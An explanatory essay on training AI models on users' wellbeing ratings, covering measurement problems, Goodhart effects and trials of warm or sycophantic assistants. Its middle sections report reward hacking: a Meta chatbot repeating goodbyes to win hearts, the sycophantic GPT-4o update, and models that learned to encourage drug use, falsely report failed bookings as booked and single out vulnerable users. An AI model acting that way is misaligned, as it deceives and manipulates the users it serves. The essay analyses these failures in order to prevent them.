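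People answer faster with practice. In their 2026 paper on data quality, Stone and colleagues report on 706 American adults who received up to 42 requests in a week. Response times fell by 32%, mostly over the first nine requests. They also describe *A screen-time-based mixture model* (Ulitzsch, Nestler and colleagues, 2024), in which the share of extremely fast answers rose from 3% to 8% over 49 assessments in seven days.

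Extremely fast answers are a fairly good sign of carelessness, but a general speed-up is not. Someone who has answered the same question 40 times no longer needs to read it, and she may have become better at telling how she feels. Schneider, Hernandez and colleagues (2023), in *Response times in Ecological Momentary Assessment (EMA)*, tried to separate these explanations with a model from cognitive psychology. In this drift diffusion model, a person gathers evidence for an answer until she has enough to decide. Leaving out the random fluctuations in the model, the time she needs is

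decision time = evidence she requires / evidence she gathers per second

If the user requires 6 units of evidence and gathers 3 per second, she takes 2 seconds to answer. A 32% drop cuts this to 1.36 seconds. We can't tell from the response time alone whether she gathered evidence faster, at 4.4 units per second, which would not harm the rating, or settled for 4.1 units, which would make it less accurate.

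Schneider and colleagues applied the model to ratings of negative feelings by 954 adults over a week and found that people gathered evidence faster and required less of it as the study went on. The model can separate these two changes because it uses the pattern of answers as well as the response times. A normal response time doesn't guarantee a careful answer. When people were working, they gathered evidence more slowly, which lengthens response times, but also required less of it, which shortens them.

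Comparisons with objective records are also mixed. Stone and colleagues' 2026 paper cites work by Hernandez and colleagues (2025) that found answers got faster but their quality changed little. The paper also cites a study of adolescents whose reports of their time on social media matched the measured time less and less well, possibly because they grew more careless.

For an assistant, careless ratings mainly shrink real differences. If 8% of the user's ratings have nothing to do with her feelings, a true difference of 2.5 points between styles shrinks to 2.3, and the number of ratings needed per style rises from 813 to about 960. Carelessness is worse when it depends on the style. For example, she might usually rate near 80 instead of her typical 60 when she is in a hurry to dismiss the question. If this happens after 3% of warm conversations and 8% of frank ones, it adds a point to the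 frank style's lead that doesn't reflect how she feels.

### Which remedies suit a product without paid participants

The easiest remedy is a shorter questionnaire. Stone and colleagues' 2022 review cites evidence that people answer fewer requests when each has 60 questions instead of 30, while the number of requests a day seems to matter less. An assistant that asks only one question can't shorten its questionnaire any further. But using a single slider rules out the best check for uniform answers, which is to compare responses to questions with opposite meanings.

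Developers could recover some of that information by rotating the questions, for example by asking about calm in the morning and irritation in the afternoon. *Planned missing data designs in experience sampling research* tested designs like this in simulations. Asking only some of the questions each time made the estimates slightly less certain but didn't bias them, because the researchers, not the participants, decided which questions went unanswered.

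Paying people to respond is hard to carry over from research to a commercial assistant, because few companies would pay every user for years. Even in research, the evidence that money helps is mixed. Howard and Lamb's unannounced bonuses made no difference to response rates, and students completed fewer surveys in the week after they won a gift card. Paying per answer could also encourage people to answer carelessly. Excluding people who rarely answer is easy, but the company would then be fitting its assistant to users who like being asked.

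Stone and colleagues (2026) suggest attention checks, which are requests such as "Move the slider to 20" that anyone who reads them can follow. A paid participant may tolerate one a day for a week, but a user who gets one every day may well turn the ratings off. Rare checks could still help a company estimate how common carelessness is across all its users, but they would be little help in judging any one rating.

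Less intrusive methods use the answers themselves. *Investigating dynamics in attentive and inattentive responding together with their contextual correlates* (Vogelsmeier, Uglanova and colleagues, 2024) presents a statistical model that separates attentive from careless answers and allows for people switching between the two from one moment to the next. The model is designed for questionnaires, and a single slider would give it much less data. Response times require no extra effort from the user, so a company could at least give less weight to answers that arrive faster than anyone could read the question.

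Statistical correction for missing ratings may work better in a product than in most studies, because it needs information about the moments when someone ignores a request, and an assistant has the conversation that came just before. If the user's messages reliably showed when she was upset, developers could weight each rating from an upset moment by 1/0.4 = 2.5 and every other rating by 1/0.9 ≈ 1.1. In the table, this would recover the true averages of 59.0 and 58.1. The method fails when she doesn't mention her distress, and some users would object to a company searching their conversations for signs of it.

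Without such information, developers can test how much their conclusion depends on the missing ratings. The frank style's lead of 0.7 points would disappear if unrated moments were, on average, more than about 14 points worse than rated ones under both styles. In the example, unrated moments were 15 points worse under the warm style and 18 under the frank one. The developers wouldn't know these figures, but they would know that a plausible gap could reverse the result.

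A newer idea is to let a language model decide what to ask and when. *Adaptive Ecological Momentary Assessment with a Hybrid Language Model* (Ahmadi, Shi and Banad, 2026) describes such a system, built from the records of 79 Dutch students. Two simple regression models propose six of 18 possible questions and a delay of 30 minutes to 12 hours before the next request. A small language model then makes the final choice and explains it.

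The language model did not improve the choice of questions. The regressions alone scored 0.85 and the full system 0.83, on a scale from 0 to 1 for how useful the chosen questions would have been. One expert involved in the project preferred the full system's output in 15 of 20 comparisons, but was judging the explanations as well as the questions. Ahmadi and colleagues tested the system only on past cases where the student had answered the next scheduled request, so they can't estimate whether it would make people answer more often.

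Adaptive timing also over-represents bad moments, because the system schedules its next request sooner when it predicts that someone will feel bad. That may be sensible in mental health care, but it biases the average rating. If upset moments under the warm style were twice as likely as other moments to prompt a request, and the user answered every time, her average would be 55 instead of 59. Developers can correct this by weighting the ratings, if every moment has some chance of a request and the system records that chance. They would also have to keep the timing out of the assistant's control, since an assistant rewarded for high ratings could learn to ask when the user is likely to be happy.

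## What happens to the ratings when a system is trained to raise them?

An assistant that learned to ask for ratings when people were already happy would earn higher ratings without making anyone happier. Researchers who use experience sampling seldom have to worry about this, because nothing in their studies adjusts itself to push the ratings up. Training, however, reinforces any behaviour that raises the ratings, whether or not they are accurate. Economists call the general problem Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once people make it their target.

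Ratings that measure feelings well in an ordinary study can still be a poor training target. Suppose a user's feelings vary from moment to moment with a standard deviation of 11 points, and how generously she rates them varies with a standard deviation of 3 points. Generosity then accounts for 3² / (11² + 3²), or 7%, of the variance in her ratings, so they are a good measure of how she feels. But an assistant compares the average ratings of different styles, whose real effects on her feelings may have a standard deviation of only 2 points. If her generosity varies between styles by the same 3 points, it accounts for 3² / (2² + 3²), or 69%, of the variance between those averages.

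### Picking the best of ten styles

Even without any such shift, the style with the best ratings is usually less good than it looks. Suppose the assistant can choose among ten styles, whose real effects on the user's feelings have a standard deviation of 2 points. She rates each style 40 times, with noise of 18 points as in the earlier calculations. The reliability of the ten averages is

reliability = 2² / (2² + 18² / 40) = 4 / 12.1 = 0.33

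so two thirds of the variation among them is luck.

If the values follow a bell curve, the highest of ten lies on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. The ten averages have a standard deviation of √12.1, or about 3.5 points, so the top-rated style appears 5.4 points better than the average style. Only a third of that lead, about 1.8 points, is real. The rest comes from chance events, such as good news from a hospital.

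More ratings largely solve this problem. With 400 ratings per style, the winning style appears 3.4 points better and is actually 2.8 points better, close to the 3.1 points the best style would achieve. One user would need almost three years to give the 4,000 ratings this requires, but a company with many users could collect them quickly.

Now suppose there is no noise, but each style also causes a reporting shift. If these shifts have a standard deviation of 3 points, the reliability is 4 / (4 + 9) = 0.31. The winner looks 5.5 points better than average but is actually 1.7 points better. This is almost the same result as with 40 noisy ratings, but here collecting more ratings would not help.

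| What distorts the comparison | Winner's apparent lead | Winner's real lead |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Noise, 40 ratings per style | 5.4 | 1.8 |
| Noise, 400 ratings per style | 3.4 | 2.8 |
| Reporting shifts, unlimited ratings | 5.5 | 1.7 |
| Reporting shifts that are larger for less helpful styles, unlimited ratings | 2.8 | −0.7 |

In the last row, the shifts and the real effects have a correlation of −0.8. This could happen if the styles that please the user most also avoid every awkward subject. The assistant then picks a style that is worse than average, but its ratings still improve.

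Training a language model in effect searches through far more than ten styles. Suppose one style in a hundred is a trick that raises the rating by 30 points without improving how the user feels. A search through ten styles has about a 10% chance of including such a trick, while a search through a thousand is almost certain to include one and will choose it. A more thorough search is therefore not always better for the user. The sizes of the shifts in all these examples are assumed.

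### Ways to raise a rating without improving a life

A system can raise a user's ratings without changing how the user feels, or it can change how they feel in a way they may have reason to regret.

| Route | Example | Seen in AI systems? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lifting only the moment of asking | A compliment just before the rating request | In a related form: a chatbot trained on heart reactions learned to say goodbye, because farewells attract hearts |
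| Flattery | Praising a reckless plan | Yes, in a widely used assistant |
| Lowering the user's standards | Telling her that nobody enjoys their work | No clear case |
| Discouraging low raters from answering | Annoying her until she ignores the requests | No clear case, though a model steered simulated users away from a task that would have earned it bad feedback |
| Changing what the user wants | Talking her out of an ambition | Only with simulated users, whom a model steered towards harmful choices |

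Briefly improving the user's mood is the hardest of these to recognise as a failure, because the user does feel better. *Smartphone-Based Psychotherapeutic Micro-Interventions to Improve Mood in a Real-World Setting* reports on people who did short psychological exercises on their phones on 13 days. They were calmer and in a better mood after the exercises than before, but their mood did not rise from day to day. A system rewarded right after each exercise would have counted the short-term improvements as successes. The people who improved most during the sessions also improved more between the first day and the last, so some of the benefit may have lasted, but the study's design can't show that the exercises caused it.

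An assistant can also raise the ratings by changing what the user wants, in which case the ratings may be perfectly accurate. Suppose a user has failed several interviews for a better job. The assistant could help her prepare for the next one, or it could gradually persuade her that a better job isn't worth the trouble. If the persuasion works, she stops being disappointed and truthfully reports feeling better. Whether her life has improved depends on whether we judge it by what she wanted before or by what she wants now. This is a milder version of the error that Hibbard conceded, in which a machine makes people easier to satisfy.

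Friends and therapists are often right when they talk someone out of an ambition. But a good friend would suggest giving up on a job because it seems unsuitable or out of reach. Training an assistant to raise wellbeing ratings favours the same suggestion whenever higher ratings follow it, even if the person would have got the job and liked it.

### Heart reactions at Meta

Meta has tried training on users' reactions at a large scale. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company used the hearts that people can add to its chatbot's replies. Only about 0.1% of replies get a heart. The researchers raised that share to 10% in a dataset of a million examples, then trained a reward model on it to predict which replies would get one.

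At first, the reward model appeared to predict hearts very well. Across ten versions of Meta's chatbot that were not trained to win hearts, its scores correlated at 0.95 with the changes in how many hearts each version received. Hearts also seemed to be a meaningful signal, because people whose first day included a larger share of them were somewhat more likely to be using the chatbot in their second week.

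Han and colleagues then trained three variants of a chatbot. They rewarded all three for helpfulness (with a weight of 0.7) and safety (0.3), and also rewarded two of them for predicted hearts. They randomly assigned users to the variants and collected at least a million messages for each.

| | No reward for hearts | Weight of 0.1 | Weight of 0.3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Change in heart reactions | – | +9.7% | +28% |
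| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations in tests | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |

People often send a heart as they end a chat, and in the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to receive one. The variant with the strongest heart reward therefore learned to say goodbye repeatedly, even in reply to gibberish or a plain "ok". Han and colleagues saw no repetitive farewells from the variant with the lower weight, but in one of their examples it replied to a user's greeting by saying it was nice chatting. Both variants asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original model.

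The gain was small in absolute terms. A 28% rise from 0.1% means 28 more hearts per 100,000 messages, while replies containing "bye" rose by about 2,080, or 74 for each additional heart. Some of those goodbyes will have fitted the conversation, and many of the hearts probably came from the more cheerful tone the researchers also noticed.

The reward model's predictions held up reasonably well under training, since users did send more hearts, but the connection between hearts and good answers weakened. Han and colleagues had found that predicted hearts and helpfulness generally went together, yet raising predicted hearts lowered helpfulness by 4% and 16%. Their explanation is that training effort is limited, so whatever goes toward hearts isn't available for helpfulness. That may be much of the reason, though the helpfulness score is only a model's estimate of what expert raters would say.

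Hearts increased most in role play, relationship support and casual companionship. A wellbeing reward would also affect these conversations most, but the experiment did not measure how users felt.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Meta's experiment compared variants side by side, whereas OpenAI made a version trained partly on user reactions the standard model in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that an update to GPT-4o, released on 24 and 25 April 2025, added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began to withdraw it on 28 April.

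Before the release, the small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. The automatic evaluations also looked good, but none of them measured sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

Asking users whether they like a model can't reveal that it has learned to please them too much. The testers' vague unease was better evidence because nobody had trained the model to satisfy the testers.

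The case does not show how much harm the thumbs data did on its own, because the update also changed how the model used memory and recent information. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o (2025)* quotes a statement from the time of the withdrawal in which the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

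*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models (2026)* treats sycophancy as a form of reward hacking, in which a system earns a high reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. If raters tend to prefer answers that agree with them, a reward model learns to score agreement highly, and training then produces more agreement. The model can do this without saying "you're right", by leaving out the evidence against the user's view.

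Anderson and colleagues describe how this can hurt people in distress. In press reports of delusional episodes, users told an assistant that they were frightened or unsure about what was happening to them, and the assistant kept affirming their interpretation instead of suggesting an ordinary explanation. Such a reply may be comforting for an hour, so a rating taken then would reward it.

Sycophancy remained common after OpenAI withdrew the update. *FIGS (2026)*, a test in which a language model plays the user over several turns, found sycophantic failures in 38–42% of conversations with a DeepSeek assistant, 57–64% with GLM and 67–72% with Gemini. Ordinary use may produce fewer failures than these test scenarios, and the test doesn't show whether training on user reactions caused the failures.

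### Simulated users who reward bad advice

Experiments with simulated users can go further than a company could with real ones. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained models that were small by 2024 standards, mainly a version of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters. Another language model played the users and supplied their approval or disapproval. The trained model behaved safely in almost all situations at first, but within a few rounds of training it learned harmful behaviour that the simulated users rewarded.

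When simulated users said they longed to take drugs or steal, the model encouraged them. When a flight booking failed, it told users the booking had succeeded. It also learned to leave out the drawbacks when users asked whether they should try something harmful, such as smoking. In that scenario, users who took the harmful step enjoyed it at first and rated the rest of the conversation more highly. The ratings therefore reflected a pleasant experience in the simulation but came too early to include its consequences.

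The researchers then ran the therapy scenario with only 2% of users vulnerable, meaning they would reward harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise these users from their descriptions and treated the other 98% well. Average ratings can easily hide this behaviour. If harmful encouragement raised the ratings of 2% of an assistant's users by 30 points, the overall average rating would rise by only 0.6 points, and a check of typical conversations would find nothing wrong.

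Williams and colleagues also let a trained model write out its reasoning before it replied. The model nearly always justified the harmful advice as good for the user's wellbeing. Written reasoning may not reflect how a model arrives at an answer, but this result suggests that developers may not be able to detect the problem by asking the assistant why it acted as it did.

The simulated users behaved as the researchers had told them to, so the experiment can't show how many real people would reward such advice. Williams and colleagues reply that their result holds even if only a small minority would. This is a fair point about shared assistants, which can learn to treat groups of users differently. An assistant trained separately on each user's ratings wouldn't need to identify vulnerable users, because it would adapt to whatever each person rewards.

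### Health apps that learn from self-reports

Several health apps have asked people about their stress or coping and used the answers to choose what to offer next. *PopTherapy* (Paredes, Gilad-Bachrach and colleagues, 2014) turned popular web applications into short exercises against stress. Ben Yehuda and colleagues report that people lost interest during a four-week study by Paredes and colleagues because the recommendations became repetitive. An exercise may work the first time but bore people by the tenth, so a program that always repeats the exercise that has worked best can make it less effective.

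Ben Yehuda and colleagues' own chatbot accounted for this by factoring in how recently it had used each kind of exercise. Its reward was the drop in the parents' stress ten minutes after an exercise, and the chatbot did better than random selection. However, a second program, designed to find moments when the parents were likely to accept, chose when the chatbot contacted them. The chatbot then asked whether it was a good time. Of 1,207 contacts, 618 led to some engagement and 566 produced both stress ratings, so the reward covered 47% of the contacts and left out the moments when parents were too busy or too upset to reply.

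Ameko and colleagues asked people with social anxiety how well their attempts to feel better had worked. Their program learned only from these attempts, which excluded the 7,617 of 12,742 original surveys in which people said they hadn't tried to change their feelings. They evaluated the program on past data and never let it advise anyone, so it could not have influenced the participants.

The largest of these trials, reported in *Using Adaptive Bandit Experiments to Increase and Investigate Engagement in Mental Health* (Kumar, Li and colleagues, 2023), sent text messages with psychological advice to 1,100 people over eight weeks. It used a less direct question, in which recipients could rate from 1 to 5 how helpful the messages were. A bandit algorithm used these ratings, with people's reported mood as context, to make choices such as whether to include a link.

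The bandit raised the ratings. On a scale from 0 to 1, messages with a link averaged 0.79 when the bandit made the choices and 0.72 when they were made at random. But users rated only 9.5% of the messages, and the program learned only from the 21% of users who gave ratings. Kumar and colleagues found similar response rates with and without a link (22% and 20%), which gives no sign that the links drove away people who would have given low ratings.

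Using people's ratings to choose exercises for them can also fail to improve other outcomes. *Multimodal Personalized Mobile Health Just-in-Time Adaptive Intervention for Occupational Stress Management* (Kunas, Jung and colleagues, 2026) reports on 46 employees who used RELAX, an app that drew on 179 short exercises. For the last three weeks, one group's app adjusted its choices to each person's own ratings, while the other group's app used everyone's combined ratings. Stress did not differ between the groups. With so many exercises, three weeks may have been too short for individual ratings to make a difference.

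In *Real-World Receptivity to Adaptive Mental Health Interventions* (Sahu, Sneh and colleagues, 2025), an app called LogMe suggested tasks such as a short walk to 70 students and asked whether they would do them at that moment. The app's reward depended on their willingness, and the researchers had told the students that they didn't need to do the tasks. The app could therefore have earned a perfect score without any student going for a walk. This reward was sensible for a study of when people are open to suggestions, but it would be a poor way to train an app meant to make people feel better.

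### Models trained on simulated emotions

Because real ratings are scarce, some researchers simulate users' feelings as well. In *RLVER*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025) gave a language model a personality, a problem and a hidden intention, and had it play a person who needed support. This simulator updated an emotion score from 0 to 100 after each reply. The reward was the score at the end of the conversation, which lasted at most ten turns.

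Training raised a small model's average score on a test of such conversations from 13.3 to 79.2. The share of conversations that ended with a score below 10 fell from 76% to 9%. But the same simulator provided the reward in training, so the model may have improved partly by learning what this simulator scores highly. The simulator's scores correlate strongly with an established questionnaire about relationships. This supports using them as a test, but is little evidence about whether the correlation holds after a model has been trained to raise them.

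During training, praise and expressions of deep empathy became much more common, while advice stayed rare. Wang and colleagues see this as a shift towards real empathy. They argue that the model wasn't exploiting the reward, because its higher scores did not simply come from longer replies. But reply length is a weak test, since the Meta variant that said "bye" almost four times as often wrote replies 2% shorter than before. More persuasive evidence comes from a separate model-based judge, which rated the trained models higher on five skills, including practical suggestions. No people took part in these comparisons, so they don't show whether a person in distress would have found the praise comforting or hollow.

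Two related projects define the simulated feeling differently. One of them, *EIBench (2026)*, keeps one score for how upset the simulated user is and another for the relationship, including the user's trust in the model, and trains on their weighted average. This distinction is useful because someone can feel relieved without trusting the assistant more. Rewarding trust for its own sake is risky, though, since a model can win trust it doesn't deserve.

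*All Learning Has an Emotional Basis, So Does Task-Oriented Dialogue (2025)* scores the simulated user's next emotion as +1, 0 or −1 and compares several possible replies to the same message. Researchers can reset a simulated user and try another reply, so outside events such as a bad night or a phone call from a hospital don't affect the comparison. They can't do this with a real person, which is why comparisons with real people need hundreds of ratings.

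All these signals differ from a rating of present wellbeing that someone gives at a random moment.

| System | What earned the reward | Difference from a randomly timed wellbeing rating |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Meta's chatbot | A heart on a reply | Users choose the moment, and unhappy users can't express it with a heart |
| GPT-4o update | Thumbs up or down, among other signals | Judges a single reply, and only when the user feels like it |
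| Models with simulated approval | A simulated user's approval | Judges the conversation, and no person is involved |
| Advice by text message | A helpfulness rating from 1 to 5 | Judges the message rather than the person's state |
| Coping strategies | How well an attempt to feel better worked | Comes from randomly timed surveys, but asks people to judge a cause |
| Stress exercises for parents | A drop in stress after ten minutes | Covers only moments when the person agreed to an exercise |
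| RELAX | A rating of an exercise | Judges the exercise, directly after it |
| LogMe | Willingness to do a task | Describes an intention, not a feeling |
| Models with simulated emotions | A simulated user's emotion score | Comes from a program's estimate of a feeling that nobody has |

### Can mixing, constraints and random timing prevent this?

A developer could answer that these failures come from careless designs, and that no sensible company would train an assistant on wellbeing ratings alone. It would combine them with other rewards, forbid harmful behaviour and ask for ratings at random moments, so that a farewell or a compliment could do little to raise them.

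Mixing wellbeing ratings with other rewards helps if the other rewards make different mistakes. In the example of ten styles with reporting shifts of 3 points, the assistant could also use a second measure, such as an expert's judgement of how much each style helps. If that measure's errors are equally large but unrelated to the shifts, choosing by the average of the two measures raises the winner's real lead from 1.7 to 2.1 points, out of a possible 3.1. If warmth also sways the expert, so that the two errors correlate at 0.7, the real lead is only 1.8 points.

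Meta and OpenAI were both already combining several rewards. At Meta, the heart reward made up less than a quarter of the total weight in the strongest variant and about 9% in the moderate one, where the share of replies containing "bye" still nearly tripled. The moderate variant lost far less helpfulness, so a low weight limits the damage. It also limits the benefit, and the method includes no rule for choosing the weight. Han and colleagues found a tolerable weight by trying several and reading the results. A user's slowly falling standards would be much harder to spot in a transcript than needless goodbyes.

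Constraints could be stricter than weights. Han and colleagues suggest rewarding predicted hearts only when the helpfulness score is high, but leave this to future work. *Towards Emotionally Intelligent and Responsible Reinforcement Learning (2025)* proposes maximising users' engagement within fixed limits on emotional harm. It includes a plan to test this in simulation, but no results.

The constraints researchers have tried have only partly worked. Williams and colleagues mixed standard safety examples into the training data, up to 75% of the total, but the harmful behaviour hardly declined. The model did score better on general safety tests, which could have given its developers false confidence. They also had another model remove harmful conversations from the training data, which reduced the harm in several scenarios. In the booking scenario, the model stopped lying about failed bookings,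 but it began to talk users out of booking in subtler ways that the filter missed, such as mentioning bad weather at the destination.

*Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue (2026)* describes a similar pattern in models trained against an AI judge. The models exploited the judge with overlong replies, needless questions and repetition. When the researchers filtered out some of these tricks and added a reward for suitable length, other tricks appeared. The tricks worked less well on a much stronger judge, which was too expensive to use in training. Better judges should therefore help, but models trained against them may learn to exploit them too.

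Feelings are also harder to check than facts. *How to post-train on a surrogate (2026)* tests a method against reward hacking on trivia questions with known answers. The researchers looked up every question in reliable web sources and confirmed the answers to 58 of the 64 in their final set. For those questions, they can show that a model was wrong to agree with a user. If an assistant's warmth raises a user's rating from 60 to 66, no outside source can confirm that she feels better.

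The case for random timing is the strongest, because it removes a weakness that many of these systems share. If a compliment lifts the user's mood by 6 points for half an hour, a rating taken right afterwards credits the assistant with all 6. A rating taken at a random moment in the next three hours has a one in six chance of falling within that half-hour, so on average it credits the assistant with 1 point, which is the correct average for the whole period. Random timing would also remove the advantage of frequent goodbyes.

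Real but brief help also becomes harder to detect. By the earlier estimate, detecting a 1-point difference takes about 5,080 ratings per style, compared with 141 for a 6-point difference. An impatient developer will be tempted to request ratings closer to the conversation, which brings the weakness back.

Random timing also leaves several ways to inflate the ratings. If the user rates her evenings more generously because a kind assistant has been with her all day, her randomly timed ratings will be inflated too. Lower standards and abandoned ambitions also affect her answers at any hour. And she can still ignore a randomly timed request when she is upset.

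None of the cases tests random timing in a conversational assistant that learns from wellbeing ratings. The nearest comparison is StayWell, which learned from mood ratings but showed no clear advantage over randomly chosen messages. Its trial reported no sign of flattery or manipulation, but the program could only choose among messages people had written in advance. An assistant that composes its own replies has far more ways to raise a rating, including ways its developers haven't thought of.

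## Do assistants that lift mood improve wellbeing over weeks?

Even if an assistant raises people's ratings by genuinely improving their mood, the improvement may be gone by the evening, and they may be no better off a month later. Several research groups have tested whether the benefit lasts by randomly assigning people to different assistants, or to an assistant or none, and following them for weeks or months. None of them trained an assistant to raise the ratings, so their results show how a better mood affects later wellbeing without the distortion such training could cause.

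### Four weeks with a warm or a cold assistant

The most informative of these trials is *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, by Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues. They recruited 2,028 British adults, representative of the population in age, gender and ethnicity. The participants talked with an AI model for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks.

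The researchers made five versions of the same language model using a steering vector, a fixed list of numbers that can be added to or subtracted from the model's internal calculations. Adding it made the model seek a relationship with the user. The model joked, claimed to have feelings and experiences, and showed a friend's interest in the user's life. Subtracting it made the model formal and impersonal. Users could not easily talk the model out of its style, whereas they often can when a written instruction sets the style. The researchers also randomised whether people discussed personal matters or debated British policy, and whether the model remembered earlier conversations.

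Participants who discussed personal matters, about half of the sample, rated their mood before and after each conversation. Relationship-seeking models raised mood by 2.53 points more than relationship-avoiding ones on a scale from 0 to 100 (95% confidence interval 1.37 to 3.69). This is almost exactly the effect that the earlier calculations assumed for an assistant's style. But the conditions favoured a large effect, because participants gave their ratings straight after the conversation and the comparison was with deliberately cold models.

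The mood benefit of relationship-seeking models seemed to fade over repeated sessions. Mood after conversations with these models fell by 0.12 points per session, compared with a non-significant 0.04 points for relationship-avoiding models. If both trends were straight lines, the advantage shrank from about 3.3 points in the first session to 1.8 in the twentieth. However, a significant fall in one group and a non-significant fall in the other don't prove that the trends differed.

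The evidence is stronger on how engaging people found the models. They rated the relationship-seeking models 11 points more engaging than the formal ones at first, but only 4 points more in the twentieth session. People had grown used to the relationship-seeking models (habituation) and had come to like the formal ones more. A company that tested the two styles for a day would therefore overestimate how much users will enjoy the warmer style after a month.

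Kirk and colleagues combined end-of-month questionnaires on depression, anxiety, general wellbeing, loneliness and social contact into scores for emotional and social health. Neither score differed discernibly between users of relationship-seeking and relationship-avoiding models. The difference was 0.00 standard deviations for emotional health (confidence interval −0.05 to 0.05) and 0.04 for social health (−0.02 to 0.10).

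These results are still consistent with a real but brief improvement in mood, which would add a little to felt wellbeing without changing how people assess their health a month later. Suppose each conversation improved a user's mood by 2.5 points for three hours, five days a week. Averaged over all her waking hours, the gain is about 0.3 points, or 0.02 standard deviations if her moods have a standard deviation of 18 points. The trial was too small to detect that. It could have detected a permanent improvement of 2.5 points, which would be about 0.14 standard deviations, almost three times the upper limit of the interval.

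### What randomisation settles in this trial

The difference in mood ratings almost certainly came from the models. Participants were assigned to models at random, so the groups should have been about equally happy at the start and had similar reasons for joining. They also took part during the same weeks and answered the same questions. Initial elevation, boredom with the questions and recovery from a period of low mood should therefore have affected all groups alike. About 9% of those who started had left by the final session, with no sign that any version caused more people to leave.

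The difference in ratings may not have come entirely from a difference in mood. A friendly model could have changed how people reported their moods, and the rating requests could have affected people differently depending on the model. Because each participant kept the same model all month, the groups could also have developed different standards for a good mood.

Changes in how people rate themselves could even have hidden some harm. If people who used a warm model also answered the final questionnaires more generously, equal scores would mean their health was worse. Nothing in the trial suggests this, but self-reports can't rule it out.

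To calculate the 2.53 points, the researchers adjusted each rating for the participant's mood just before that conversation. From the second day on, that earlier mood could already reflect the previous day's conversation, so the adjustment removes any benefit that lasted overnight, and the figure measures only the lift within a session. Testing for a lasting benefit would mean checking whether people with warm models came to their daily conversations in a better mood as the weeks went by.

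The trial also cannot separate the effects of warmth from those of flattery. In the researchers' tests, sycophancy rose steadily from 37% when the model was steered strongly away from relationship-seeking to 89% when it was steered strongly towards it. Both settings were more extreme than those used in the trial.

In a second study by Kirk and colleagues, 1,506 other people had one conversation with the model and then no contact with it for a month. People who had debated policy every weekday ended the month with emotional health 0.09 standard deviations better than this group's. People who had discussed personal matters showed no such advantage. The researchers suggest that personal conversations with AI may be a missed opportunity rather than a direct harm.

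That comparison is weaker because people were not randomly assigned to the studies. Those willing to commit to a month of daily sessions may have had steadier lives or been more hopeful about the experience. They also answered many more questions, which could itself explain some of the difference. Within the month-long trial, participants were randomly assigned a topic, and personal conversations led to slightly worse emotional health than political ones, by 0.06 standard deviations. This is better evidence, but it can't show whether the personal conversations worsened emotional health or the political ones improved it.

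### Liking an assistant less and wanting it more

Addiction researchers distinguish liking, the pleasure an experience gives, from wanting, the drive to have it again. The two usually go together, but a gambler may feel a strong urge to play long after the games have stopped being fun. Kirk and colleagues looked for a mild form of this separation. They measured liking by how likeable and engaging people found the model, and wanting by asking each week how sad people felt that the week's conversations were over.

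Relationship-seeking models increased this sadness by 6 points out of 100 and the feeling of being understood by 10. Over the month, the feeling of being understood declined, while sadness grew by about 2 points a week across all versions and slightly faster with relationship-seeking models. For 23% of participants, wanting rose while liking fell. The researchers estimate that one more person shows this pattern for every 23 who use a relationship-seeking model instead of a relationship-avoiding one.

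The 23% is a rough figure because it counts any upward or downward trend, however slight, and each person's trend in wanting is based on only four weekly answers. Most of the rise in sadness came in the final week, when participants were about to lose the model for good, so it may reflect sadness about the ending rather than craving. When participants could either say goodbye to the model or leave without doing so, 44% said goodbye, but relationship-seeking models did not produce more goodbyes on average. Stronger evidence comes from participants' plans, as those who had used a relationship-seeking model rated themselves about 6 points more likely to seek AI companionship in future.

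Participants found the models most appealing, and became most attached to them, when relationship-seeking was set to half the maximum strength tested in the trial. The researchers estimated that the typical model released in 2025 was already more than halfway from neutral to that level.

A company that rewards its assistant when users return is rewarding their desire to use it, and could get more visits from people who enjoy them less. Mood ratings are a better reward in this respect because they should fall when the pleasure fades, but they would not reveal a growing attachment that leaves mood unchanged.

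### Flattery, advice and company

An assistant that briefly lifts mood may also make people less satisfied with their social lives. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that randomly assigned 1,364 Americans to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging assistant, or to none. Those with an assistant discussed personal questions with it every other day for three weeks. People with the sycophantic assistant felt better after their conversations, but they reported less satisfaction with their real-world social contacts than people with the neutral one. Their ratings averaged 5.51 compared with 5.70 on a seven-point scale, a difference of about 3 points on a 100-point scale.

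They spent no less time with other people. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that effortless understanding from an assistant raises the standard by which users judge their friends. If so, the friendships may be as good as before, but people who find their friends disappointing may eventually see less of them. The researchers had planned this measure as exploratory, so the result needs confirming in a new trial. Even so, it is a reason for caution about training an assistant on mood alone. In another of their experiments, 55% of 500 people who had tried all three styles wanted to continue with the sycophantic one.

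Talking about a problem can lower wellbeing at first. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025), 2,302 British adults each had one 20-minute conversation with GPT-4o. Most discussed their health, career or relationships, while a control group talked about hobbies. Straight afterwards, those who had discussed a personal issue had slightly lower wellbeing than the control group. Two to three weeks later, about three quarters of them said they had followed the advice, but their wellbeing was not detectably different from the control group's.

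Because the control group also talked with a chatbot, the trial can't show whether either conversation was better than none. It does show that small talk about hobbies would have scored higher on an immediate rating, and that this advantage did not last. The trial also did not find the delayed benefit that the frank style had in the example of the loan to a friend, perhaps because one conversation is too little or because most of the advice concerned smaller matters.

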